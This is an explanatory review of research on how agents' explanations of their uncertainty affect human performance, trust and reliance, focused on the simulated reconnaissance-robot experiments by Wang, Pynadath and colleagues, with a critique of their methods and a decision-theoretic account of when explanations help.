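# Explaining an agent's uncertainty: effects on human performance, trust and reliance

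## What it means for an agent to explain its uncertainty

Agents such as robots, diagnostic programs and AI assistants give people advice that is sometimes wrong, and many of them compute some estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. An agent explains its uncertainty when it gives part of that estimate, or the reasons behind it, to the person who has to act. The explanation can be a percentage, a spoken "I'm not sure, but", a chart of possible values, or a list of what the system could not detect. Researchers in human-robot interaction and human-AI decision-making study how these explanations affect people's performance, their use of the advice and their trust in its source.

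*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes a computer simulation in which a person and a scouting robot search a foreign town, building by building. The robot scans each building and reports "safe" or "dangerous". The person then decides whether to wear protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds to put on and about as long to take off. If the person enters without the gear and the building holds gunmen or toxic chemicals, they are fatally injured and the team has to restart its search of the whole town.

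Suppose the robot scans the doctor's office and reports "safe", which is a recommendation to go in without gear. The robot bases this recommendation on its belief, meaning the probability that its software gives to each possible state of the world, perhaps 67% that the office is safe and 33% that it is not. ("Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a mind.) The recommendation leaves out most of this information, since the robot can report "safe" at either 67% or 99%. An explanation of uncertainty is anything added to the recommendation that restores some of the missing information, such as "I am 67% confident about this assessment."

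### How noisy sensors produce a belief

The robot's software treats the search as a partially observable Markov decision problem, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means the robot gets sensor readings rather than direct knowledge of the facts. "Markov" means the present state of the world contains everything that matters for what happens next. It is a "decision problem" because the software has to choose actions based on their likely results.

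The agent can calculate its belief that a building is dangerous from how common gunmen are and how often its camera is wrong. In a made-up example, half the buildings in town hold gunmen. The camera misses gunmen in 30% of the buildings that hold them and raises a false alarm in 10% of the buildings that don't. Out of 100 buildings, the camera would show nothing in 15 of the 50 with gunmen and 45 of the 50 without. So when the camera shows nothing, the agent's belief in danger drops from 50% to 25%, because 15 of those 60 buildings hold gunmen.

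A microphone can change the belief in danger again. If it picks up friendly talk in 20% of buildings with gunmen and 60% of the others, and its errors are independent of the camera's, then detecting friendly talk lowers the belief in danger to 10%, and not detecting it raises the belief to 40%. These figures come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the new reading in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one.

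The belief can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, because the software relies on assumed figures for the sensors' accuracy. If the camera misses gunmen 60% of the time but the software assumes 30%, the robot will report a 25% chance of danger after a clear picture when the chance is actually 40%. An agent can therefore report its confidence even when that confidence is poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the agent is right.

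To turn its belief into a recommendation, the software simulates what would follow from declaring the building safe or dangerous, weights each outcome by the belief, and scores it against a set of goals: finishing the search, keeping the teammate healthy and saving time. It then picks the declaration with the best expected score. As Wang and colleagues point out, a designer who lowers the weight on health gets a robot that may let its teammate walk into potentially dangerous buildings to finish sooner. "Safe" therefore means safe enough given the weights on these goals, which the person at the door may not share.

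### The parts that can go into a sentence

Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for the parts of the model, and the software fills in the model's current figures. The examples below follow those templates closely.

| Part of the model | What it contains | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The probability of each possible state | "I am 67% confident that this office is safe." |
| Observation | The latest sensor readings | "My chemical sensor has found traces of something toxic." |
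| Sensor accuracy | How often each sensor errs | "My camera misses armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Likely outcome | What an action would probably lead to | "Without gear, you have a 33% chance of injury in there." |
| Goal | What counts as a gain or a cost | "The gear will protect you, but it will slow you down." |

Each of these sentences gives the person different information. The belief sentence shows how sure the robot is, but not why. The observation sentence gives the evidence, and the sensor-accuracy sentence shows how much weight that evidence deserves. Someone who had both could in principle redo the robot's calculation, but would be unlikely to do so while standing at the door of a building. The goal sentence contains no uncertainty, but it helps explain why a one-in-three chance of danger led to a warning in one building and might not have in another.

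In a companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill note that probability and confidence are generally different concepts and that they use the probability as an approximation of confidence. In ordinary speech, confidence often also covers how much evidence lies behind an estimate. This robot would say it was 67% confident whether its estimate came from one glance or a dozen scans.

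### Performance, trust and reliance

Performance is how well the task goes. In the town search, one can count correct decisions (gear on where there is danger, gear off where there is none) or successful missions, and the two measures can give different results. For example, someone who wears the gear into every building never gets hurt, but most of their decisions are wrong if the town is mostly safe.

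Trust is a person's judgement of how far they can depend on the agent, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They advise researchers to pair any trust scale with a measure of behaviour. Reported trust and behaviour can differ in either direction. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, observe that a person may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may highly trust a system that happens to agree with them even though they have never assessed its advice.

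On the behavioural side, compliance is the easiest thing to compute: the number of decisions that match the agent's recommendation, divided by the number of all decisions. Reliance, which means acting *on* the recommendation, is harder to observe. The person who wears gear everywhere matches every "dangerous" report without having paid attention to a single one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count only the cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. Their reliance level is

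Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own judgement),

and it has no value where the two agree.

That definition requires knowing what the person would have done alone. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, people answer first, see the advice, and then answer again. When there is no first answer, researchers can use a control group instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance from how much closer people's decisions are to the advice when they receive it than when they don't. Committing to an answer beforehand may change how people treat the advice. Comparisons with a control group give only averages, so they cannot show who changed their mind.

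Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call reliance appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. They measure it with two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

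### Ten recommendations

Compliance alone can be very misleading. Suppose an agent makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and each decision has only two options, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation decides correctly. Four people each follow seven of the ten. In the table, reliance discrimination is the acceptance rate for right recommendations minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

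| Person | Right ones followed (of 7) | Wrong ones followed (of 3) | Compliance | Reliance discrimination | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 70% | 100% − 0% = +100 points | 10 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 70% | 86% − 33% = +52 points | 8 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 70% | 71% − 67% = +5 points | 6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 70% | 57% − 100% = −43 points | 4 |

A study that reported only compliance would find no difference among these people, even though C follows almost at random and D would do better by reversing every choice.

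Reliance discrimination cannot replace performance as a measure, though. Someone who followed all ten recommendations would score zero on it and still get seven decisions right, more than C. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, criticize the literature for often conflating reliance with decision quality, and the example shows that the two can differ. Guo and colleagues separate the two sources of error by comparing the person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information and follows the AI equally often. The reasoner can do better only by choosing better cases in which to follow it. They call the person's shortfall "discrimination loss" and measure it in the payoffs of the task, so it is not the same quantity as the difference in the table. "Reliance loss" is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too seldom.

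There is also a serious objection to sorting decisions by whether the agent turned out to be right, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls outcome-graded reliance. The paper argues that this makes the verdict depend on luck. Its alternative, strategy-graded reliance, counts deferring to the AI as appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome. In the town search, if a report of "safe" has an 80% chance of being right, putting on the gear may still be sensible, because it takes only a minute and a fatal injury means starting over. When the building turns out to be safe, outcome grading records that choice as underreliance. Counts of over- and underreliance are still useful, but when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, some of the "errors" are good decisions.

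### Vague words and vague advice

"Probably safe" is vague because one listener may take it to mean 60% and another 95%. Giving a number would remove this ambiguity.

A message can also be precise without helping the person decide what to do. Suppose the robot reports that its chemical sensor has found nothing and that its camera has detected no armed gunmen. If the camera tends to miss gunmen, it will report none in many dangerous buildings as well as in safe ones. Wang and colleagues describe this problem with a two-sensor message: a person who has worked out that the camera is unreliable still cannot tell whether to put on the gear. Adding the microphone could help, since unfriendly voices are a reason to be cautious even when the camera detects no gunmen.

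A vague statement can also be informative. If the robot says "Something seems off in here" mainly about buildings it has misjudged, the person has a good reason to use the gear.

This second problem, vagueness about action, matters most for whether an explanation helps. An explanation that is vague in this sense leaves the person unsure what to do next, however it is worded. A decision-facilitating explanation, Wang and colleagues' term, helps the person tell when to follow the recommendation and when to do something else. Which label fits an explanation depends on who receives it and what they have to decide. The two-sensor report doesn't help the person at the door decide what to do, but it might help a technician find the broken camera.

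### What a user study has to compare

To show that an explanation helped, a study needs to compare people who get the explanation with people who get the same recommendations without it, ideally assigned at random. A comparison with people who have no agent tests the value of the agent as a whole. The recommendations must be the same in both groups because a new message can easily introduce new advice. If the explained version adds "I would wear the gear" and people then wear it more, the extra instruction may be the reason.

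The agent also has to be wrong some of the time. If it never errs, the best policy is to follow every recommendation, so explaining its uncertainty can at most persuade a hesitant person to comply. Reliance discrimination cannot be computed either, because there are no wrong recommendations to accept. Having only a few errors is not much better, because with three wrong recommendations, one changed decision moves a person's acceptance rate for wrong advice by 33 percentage points. The kind of error matters too. If a robot misses dangers but never raises a false alarm, its "dangerous" reports are always right, and people need to question only its "safe" reports.

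Finally, the study has to record what people did and how it turned out, because a participant can rate an explanation as clear and then make the same choices as before. A useful benchmark, from Guo and colleagues, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following one's own judgement. In the ten-recommendation example, always following the agent yields seven correct decisions, so an explanation that raised C's score from six to seven would only have matched that policy. The study also has to record time. Putting the gear on and taking it off at all eight buildings of a mission takes about eight minutes, and an explanation that safely cut this to four would have helped even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

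## The reconnaissance robot experiments

Wang and colleagues ran the town search as an online experiment with 220 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person worked with one version of the simulated robot for three missions of eight buildings, making 24 decisions about the protective gear, and filled in a questionnaire after each mission. Participants received $10 for a session of up to 90 minutes. Only three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue, and only one was on active military service.

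The robot had eight versions, combining two levels of ability with four kinds of message. The high-ability robot was right about every building. The low-ability robot had a working chemical sensor and microphone, but its faulty camera didn't detect armed gunmen. It therefore sometimes reported that a dangerous building was "safe", but its "dangerous" reports were always right. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), a later analysis of the same data, explains that the researchers had scripted the sensor readings. Everyone who worked with the faulty robot therefore got the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations, and their results differed only because of the message and their own choices.

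### The four messages

| Message | What the robot added to its recommendation | Extract |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Nothing | "I think the place is safe." |
| Two sensors | Readings from the chemical sensor and the camera | "I have not detected any armed gunmen in the Cafe." |
| Three sensors | The same two readings and one from the microphone | "My microphone picked up a friendly conversation." |
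| Confidence | The robot's probability for its own assessment | "I am 78% confident about this assessment." |

The confidence figure came directly from the robot's belief. When gunmen were present, the faulty camera showed nothing, while the microphone could pick up suspicious talk. This conflict lowered the robot's confidence, so it was less confident in its mistaken reports than in its correct ones. Someone who received the three-sensor message could notice the conflict directly, but the two-sensor message didn't show it.

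### Results with the faulty robot

Wang and colleagues excluded 18 people who had skipped questions or left early, and analysed 202. The table's group sizes for the 105 who worked with the faulty robot come from a follow-up paper, *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017).

| Faulty robot | Recommendation only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
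|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 21 | 23 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding of its decisions (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

The three-sensor group and the confidence group each scored significantly higher than the recommendation-only group and the two-sensor group on mission success, correct decisions, trust and felt understanding (p < .05). The two-sensor group did not differ significantly from the recommendation-only group, which received no explanation, on mission success, correct decisions or trust. The three-sensor and confidence groups did not differ significantly on any measure, and compliance did not differ significantly between any two groups.

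The percentage of correct decisions is a better guide than mission success to how much people had learned about when to follow the robot. In the companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%, or four reports in 24. Someone who always followed its recommendations would therefore have made 83% of decisions correctly. The recommendation-only group managed 71.9%, so its members would have done better by always following the robot. The two-sensor group was also well below the 83% benchmark, while the three-sensor group beat it by about four points and the confidence group by about nine. Mission success exaggerates the differences between groups because a single unprotected entry into a dangerous building can make a whole mission fail. In the companion paper, it correlates only weakly with correct decisions (r = .20).

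The nearly flat compliance figures hide a large change in *which* reports people followed. The papers don't break compliance down by whether the robot was right, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Let e be the share of the robot's reports that are wrong, F the share of reports that people followed, C the share of correct decisions, and w the share of all decisions in which people followed a wrong report. With two options per building, a correct decision is either a right report followed or a wrong one rejected, so

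C = (F − w) + (e − w), and therefore w = (e + F − C) / 2.

For the recommendation-only group, w is (16.7 + 74.2 − 71.9) / 2 = 9.5% of all decisions. Since only 16.7% of the reports were wrong, this group followed about 57% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for every group gives:

| Estimate for the faulty robot | Recommendation only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
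| Right reports followed | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong reports followed | 57% | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| Reliance discrimination | +21 points | +22 points | +58 points | +68 points |

Gurney and colleagues put the faulty robot's accuracy at 80% rather than 83%, but using their figure changes these estimates by only a few points. With the better messages, people rejected more of the wrong reports and fewer of the correct ones. Because correct reports outnumbered wrong ones five to one, compliance with the unreliable robot rose slightly overall.

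### The perfect robot, and how the researchers read the results

With the high-ability robot, none of the explanations had a significant effect on trust, felt understanding, correct decisions or mission success. Wang and colleagues had hoped for an effect, since people often under-use reliable machines. They suggest that participants who never saw the robot make a mistake had no reason to study its explanations of its confidence or sensors. There was also less room for improvement, because people who got only recommendations from the perfect robot already followed 93.4% of them, according to the companion paper.

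They conclude in the main paper that explanations helped only when they made it easier to decide what to do. Messages that left people unsure how to act did no better than no message, and people distrusted the robot just as much as if it had explained nothing. People who saw the confidence message could work out a rule, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence was below 75%. The three-sensor message allowed a similar rule about the microphone, but people who saw only two readings had no such rule to use. The next section discusses why this follows from the probabilities.

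### One dataset and three headlines

The main paper combines two rounds of data collection. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) had already reported the first round, which compared the two-sensor message with no explanation in 121 people. The explanation had no significant effect on mission success or trust. However, people with the faulty robot reported understanding it better when it explained itself (5.0 against 4.2 out of 7, p = .03).

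The 2016 companion paper analyzes 140 people in the recommendation-only, three-sensor and confidence groups. Its averages match the main paper's almost everywhere, often to the decimal, so these are almost certainly the same participants with the two-sensor group left out. The paper doesn't mention that group, and leaving it out makes a large difference to whether explanations appear to help. The next table pools the groups that received explanations, weighted by size, and compares their mission success with the 52.2% for people who got only recommendations from the faulty robot.

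| Explained groups included | Their mission success | Difference from recommendation only |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | 43.0% | −9 points |
| Three sensors and confidence | 95.4% | +43 points |
| All three | 73.8% | +22 points |

The companion paper therefore concludes that explanations improved trust, transparency and team performance, especially when the robot's ability was low. This fairly describes the groups in it, but someone who read only that paper would not learn that an explanation built from the same sentence templates had improved neither trust nor performance. The main paper's abstract is not much better, since it credits "the added explanation capability" in general, and the important qualification appears only in the results and discussion.

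Leaving the group out also changed the result of a significance test. In both papers, people made 82.8% correct decisions without an explanation and 90.0% with the confidence message, averaged over both robots. The difference is significant in the companion paper but not in the main one, probably because the main paper compares four groups instead of three. That means correcting for six pairwise comparisons rather than three, which makes significance harder to reach.

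The two papers also describe a "correct decision" differently. In the main paper, wearing gear in a safe building is a mistake. In the companion paper, a correct decision is one "ending in safety", which would count unnecessary gear as correct. The results fit the main paper's description. With the perfect robot, the companion paper reports the same percentages for compliance and correct decisions (93.4% with recommendations only, 93.0% with three sensors and 87.8% with confidence), as one would expect if every departure from a perfect recommendation counted as a mistake. If safety alone mattered, people who wore gear in safe buildings would have scored higher on correctness than on compliance.

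The papers also contain smaller inconsistencies. The group sizes in the companion paper add up to 142 rather than 140, and its rows for the two robots appear to be swapped. It lists 30, 21 and 23 people for the perfect robot, but the 2017 follow-up gives those numbers for the faulty one, which fits the published averages better. The 2015 paper reports 1.7 successful missions out of three with the faulty robot, whereas the later averages imply about 1.4 for what seem to be the same people, and the later papers don't explain the change. These inconsistencies don't overturn the result, but they suggest treating the exact figures as approximate.

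### How well does the finding hold up?

The most serious problem is that the successful and unsuccessful messages were never tested in the same round. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence messages in the second round, after the first had found no significant effect. The recommendation-only groups in the later papers are the same sizes as in the first round (30 with the faulty robot and 31 with the perfect one), so the second round apparently had no such group. (The companion paper instead attributes the larger recommendation-only groups to extra recruitment after a server failure.) If the second round had no such group, random assignment made people comparable only within each round, and every significant difference between explanations in the faulty-robot table is also a difference between rounds. Neither comparison within a round (recommendation only against two sensors,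 and three sensors against confidence) shows a significant effect on performance.

However, the finding is also more credible because Wang and colleagues proposed the interpretation before they had the data that confirmed it, rather than fitting it to the results afterwards. In the 2015 paper, they had already written that knowing about the bad camera left participants "at a loss of what to do". They then designed two messages to fix that problem, and both worked.

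Results with the perfect robot can help show whether the rounds differed for reasons other than the message, since no message can help people catch errors that the robot doesn't make. In the first round, 77.4% of the recommendation-only group's missions with the perfect robot succeeded, and the published averages imply about 76% for the two-sensor group. The second-round groups reached 91.7% with three sensors and 94.7% with confidence. These differences were not significant, but they follow the same pattern as the faulty-robot results. If a gap of that size came from the round rather than the message, it would account for over a third of the 41- to 45-point gain in mission success, leaving about 27 points.

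On correct decisions, however, the second-round groups did no better than the recommendation-only group with the perfect robot, and the confidence group scored almost six points lower. With the faulty robot, the second-round groups scored 15 and 20 points higher than the recommendation-only group. If the second-round workers had simply been more careful or able, they should have done better with both robots. Wang and colleagues also found a significant interaction between the robot's ability and the explanation for both mission success (p = .0008) and correct decisions (p < .0001). The messages therefore probably helped people with the faulty robot, but probably by less than the rise in mission success from about half to nearly all missions suggests.

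#### People who left

Wang and colleagues noticed that incomplete entries occurred only where the robot gave explanations. The first round had 121 people and the second-round groups in the companion paper total 81, which together make the 202 in the main analysis. So all the losses seem to have come from the second round, and none from the two-sensor group. The second round was meant to have 25 people in each of four groups, so about one in five is missing. If people who were doing badly were more likely to give up, the results from those who remained would make the new messages look better than they were.

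Missing participants can't explain the result for the faulty robot. Two of 25 people are missing from the confidence group and four of 25 from the three-sensor group. Even if all six had failed every mission, the success rates would have been 89% and 79%, against 52% with recommendations only. A larger share of participants, apparently around a quarter, is missing for the perfect robot, which may be one reason its second-round groups completed more missions.

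#### Other differences between the messages

The two-sensor message differed from the three-sensor message in more than the missing microphone. In the published example, it ends with the robot warning against entering without protective gear and adding that "the protective gear will slow you down a little." The researchers dropped this advice from the new messages because it was redundant and made the text longer. The example accompanies a "dangerous" report, whereas the faulty robot's errors were all "safe" reports, so the advice probably didn't put anyone in danger. Still, repeatedly reminding people that the gear would slow them down might have discouraged them from wearing it. A clean test would have used two messages identical except for the microphone sentence.

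#### Small groups and null results

The planned group size was 30 people in the first round and 25 in the second. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference between the two-sensor message and no explanation doesn't show that they are equally good. The papers give no standard deviations, but if individual success rates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, which seems a reasonable guess when each person has only three missions, the 95% interval for the nine-point deficit would run from roughly −27 to +9 points. The two-sensor message could therefore have lowered success substantially or raised it a little. Subject to the problem with the rounds, the data do rule out that it helped about as much as the other two messages. The three-sensor and confidence messages did about equally well, but with groups of 21 and 23, a moderate difference between them could easily have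 gone unnoticed.

Gurney and colleagues found complete answers to the questions about the robot's ability for only 78 people in this dataset, but could use answers from 199 for the other two parts of the trust questionnaire. The 2016 papers don't mention missing answers on this scale, so their trust averages may rest on partial answers for many participants. I would therefore put less weight on these averages than on the decisions recorded in the logs.

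### Did later experiments repeat the result?

The 2017 paper, a reanalysis, helps explain how trust in a defective robot could rise above 6 out of 7. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with the share of correct decisions (r = .54) than with compliance (r = .28). Reported trust was highest among people who ignored the robot's mistake and then followed its next recommendation. People seem to have given the robot credit when they and the robot together got things right.

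*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) is the closest thing to a replication. In this study, 61 students at a military school each completed eight missions of 15 buildings, each time with what they were told was a new robot. Half the robots stated their confidence and half gave only recommendations. The study also varied whether the robot looked like a dog or a machine, and whether it admitted its errors and promised to update its algorithms. Every robot had the bad camera and was wrong about three of the 15 buildings.

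The rules made it harder to succeed by always wearing the protective gear or never wearing it. A mission lasted at most ten minutes. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds per building, so wearing it in every building used up all ten minutes. Entering one of the four dangerous buildings without it carried a three-minute penalty, so never wearing it led to twelve minutes of penalties.

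| | Recommendation only | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the parts that needed repair | 41.4% | 27.5% |

All five differences were significant. Always following the robot would have produced 80% correct decisions, so people again did worse than that without an explanation and better with a confidence figure. The same students saw both kinds of robot in a balanced order, so the gain can't come from a difference between two rounds of recruitment, which makes this better evidence for the confidence message than the original comparison. Compliance fell as decisions improved, whereas in 2016 it rose, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of success.

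On the repair question, students who were given a percentage were worse at identifying the broken parts, which confirmed a concern the researchers had in 2016. A percentage doesn't show which sensor has failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without the percentage had to work out what was wrong with the robot, and that those who had it didn't bother.

Neither of the other variations had much effect. Admitting mistakes did not significantly affect any measure overall. It may have raised trust a little when the robot gave only recommendations (from 2.86 to 3.13), but the students had no chance to see whether a robot kept its promise to improve. Average trust was 3.96 for the dog and 4.10 for the machine, but the difference was not quite significant. The dog was clearly trusted less in the first mission (3.58 against 4.39), but this gap had faded by the second.

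#### An unusually informative percentage

*Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the robot's reports for one complete mission of this study. The robot's confidence was 63% in all three of its errors and at least 86% in all twelve of its correct reports. Anyone who followed the robot when its confidence was above 80% and ignored it otherwise would have made no mistakes. A real system's confidence will rarely separate errors from correct reports so neatly, so the study shows what people can do with a nearly ideal signal.

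Even then, many didn't use it perfectly. Of the 68 people who completed that mission, with or without confidence figures, eleven followed every recommendation and eight made every decision correctly. Another six behaved as if they were ignoring every report below 90%. This protected them from the three wrong "safe" reports, but it also led them to ignore a correct "dangerous" report at 86%. They entered a contaminated building without gear, even though an 86% chance of danger is an excellent reason to wear it. Experience seems to have helped, as nine people had a perfect sequence of decisions in the first mission and 16 did in the last.

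#### Robots that learn

The 2018 study had no vague explanation, so it could repeat only half of the 2016 finding. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) comes closer to repeating the other half, though with a different kind of robot and message. Its robot learned from its results and represented its current policy as a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the sensor readings. The robot could explain a decision by naming the readings that led to it. It could also explain what it had learned, for example by telling its teammate that it had been wrong about a building and whether it would give the same recommendation for the same readings in future.

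According to Gurney and colleagues' summary, people searched 45 buildings with a robot that explained nothing, only its decisions, or both its decisions and its learning. The group that received both explanations made significantly more correct decisions than either of the others. Gurney and colleagues report no such benefit from explaining decisions alone, even though those messages told people exactly which sensor reading led to the recommendation.

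This resembles the failure of the two-sensor message, since knowing how the robot will respond to the same readings next time could well help a person decide whether to follow it, in a way that hearing the current reading doesn't. But it isn't clearly a second case, because the successful message was also longer and described changes to the robot's policy instead of stating how sure the robot was. Its users also complied significantly more than the other groups, mainly because they were readier to follow advice to leave the gear *off*, whereas in 2016 the better messages had helped people with the faulty robot partly by getting them to put the gear on when it wrongly reported "safe". The benefit of a stated confidence level has therefore been repeated on this testbed under better conditions, but the evidence for a contrast between vague and decision-facilitating explanations of uncertainty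 still comes mainly from the 2016 data.

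## Why an explanation can leave performance unchanged

The two-sensor message accurately reported the robot's readings, but people who received it did no better than people who received only a recommendation. At each door, they chose between a small, certain loss and a larger, uncertain one. Information can improve such a choice only by changing it, and some accurate messages never change what people choose.

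### The action threshold

Call the cost of a precaution C, the loss it would prevent L, and the probability of harm p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain, while someone who skips it loses pL on average. The precaution is therefore the better choice when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

The action threshold is the ratio C / L. In the town search, the gear takes about 60 seconds to put on and take off. Suppose, for illustration, that an injury would lose the searcher 600 seconds. The threshold is then 60 / 600 = 10%. A building that is 85% likely to be safe has a 15% chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold, so the searcher should wear the gear.

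The threshold in the experiment probably fell during each mission. According to Wang and colleagues, an injury sent the team back to the beginning, so an injury at the eighth building wasted much more work than one at the first. A larger loss lowers the threshold, so people had more reason to be careful towards the end.

### What a message is worth

The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety, so a 20% chance of danger means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With odds, Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication:

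new odds of danger = old odds × Pr(message | danger) / Pr(message | safety).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the message occurs in dangerous buildings and in safe ones. If it occurs equally often in both, the ratio is 1 and the message doesn't change the odds, however detailed it is.

Suppose 20% of the buildings the faulty robot calls "safe" are dangerous, and its camera never reports gunmen. (The probabilities here are illustrative.) The sentence "I have not detected any armed gunmen" then accompanies every "safe" report, right or wrong, so hearing it leaves the chance of danger at 20%.

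The example can be extended with a microphone that detects hostile talk in 90% of dangerous buildings and 10% of safe ones. Detecting hostile talk multiplies the odds of danger by nine, from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a 69% chance. Detecting none divides the odds by nine, leaving a 2.7% chance. The 10% threshold lies between these figures, so the person should wear the gear after hostile talk and leave it off otherwise. The table gives the average cost for each building that the robot calls "safe".

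| Policy | Time spent on gear | Expected time lost to injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the robot | 0 s | 20% × 600 = 120 s | 120 s |
| Always wear gear | 60 s | 0 s | 60 s |
| Follow the microphone | 26% × 60 = 15.6 s | 2% × 600 = 12 s | 27.6 s |
| Know the truth in advance | 20% × 60 = 12 s | 0 s | 12 s |

The microphone picks up hostile talk in 26% of these buildings (18% dangerous and 8% safe). Another 2% are dangerous buildings where it picks up nothing.

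The value of information is the expected payoff from choosing the best action after each message, minus the expected payoff from the best single action without any message. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies this standard quantity to explanations of AI systems. Here the microphone is worth 60 − 27.6 = 32.4 seconds per building. The baseline is always wearing gear rather than obeying the robot, because an ideal decision maker without the microphone would always wear it.

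The camera sentence has no value by the same measure. If one action is best after every possible message, an ideal decision maker takes that action regardless and does just as well without a message.

A message can also stop being useful when the stakes change. If the time penalty for an injury were 3,000 seconds, the threshold would be 2%, and the person should wear gear even when the microphone detects nothing. If the penalty were only 80 seconds, the threshold would be 75%, and the person should leave the gear off even after hostile talk. In both cases, the microphone would be as accurate as before, but its report would not change what the person should do.

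#### How a percentage does the same work

Suppose the robot takes the microphone into account and reports "safe" with 97% confidence when the microphone picks up nothing and 65% when it picks up hostile talk. These two figures divide the buildings into the same groups as the microphone does, so they are also worth 32.4 seconds. The 65% is far too high, since the true chance of safety in those buildings is 31%. But the error doesn't change the decision, because a 35% chance of danger is already enough to justify wearing gear.

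A robot that attached "80% confident" to every "safe" report could be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help a person decide when to wear gear. A figure that varies can also fail to help if the best choice stays the same. If the robot was 75% confident about half the buildings and 85% confident about the rest, the chance of danger would be 25% or 15%, and wearing gear would be the right choice in both cases.

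The example also shows why a single cut-off, such as the 75% that Wang and colleagues suggest, is not enough. With a 10% threshold, it makes sense to leave the gear off only if a "safe" report has at least 90% confidence, but a "dangerous" report justifies wearing it at far lower confidence. Some of the military students made the mistake of using one cut-off for both kinds of report with the 86% warning.

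### Why didn't people just wear the gear?

This account doesn't easily explain why people who received the two-sensor message did so badly with the faulty robot. Only 43% of their missions succeeded, though they could have protected themselves from every danger by wearing the gear in every building, which Wang and colleagues call the sensible yet conservative decision. An ideal decision maker with a useless message falls back on the best fixed policy, and these people evidently didn't. By the estimate in the previous section, they followed more than half of the robot's wrong "safe" reports.

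Participants may not have worked out that the camera was faulty. They found out whether the robot had been right each time they entered a building, but its mistakes were rare. In the later study with military students, fewer than half of those who got only recommendations could name the parts that needed repair. But people could protect themselves without knowing the cause, just by noticing how often a "safe" report turned out to be wrong.

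Other people may have noticed the errors without adopting the safe default of wearing gear everywhere. That would mean overruling every "safe" report, including the majority that are right, and the message contained no suggestion to do so.

People may also have considered the gear and disliked the time it took. Their pay was a flat $10 whether or not they were injured, and the injuries were simulated. Anyone who minded an injury less than a 300-second delay had a threshold above 20%, and would have been right to leave the gear off in the worked example.

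The later study shows how close this choice can be. Putting on gear took 40 seconds and an injury added 180, so gear saved time on average only when the chance of injury without it was above 22%. In the mission for which the researchers published the robot's reports, the robot called 14 buildings "safe" and was wrong about three of them, or 21%. Obeying it throughout would have added 580 seconds, wearing gear everywhere 600, and following its confidence figures perfectly 160. The 2016 experiment had no such fixed penalty, so the same calculation isn't possible for the two-sensor group.

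The 2016 data don't show which explanation is right. The researchers asked people whether they felt they understood the robot, not what they believed about its camera, and the published averages don't show whether people wore the gear more often after an injury. A better test would have people estimate the danger after each "safe" report. Someone who answered 2% hadn't noticed the problem. If people who answered 20% still left the gear off, the researchers could make it quicker to put on. That should lead people to wear it more often if they had been weighing the danger against the delay, but not if they had never thought of overruling the robot.

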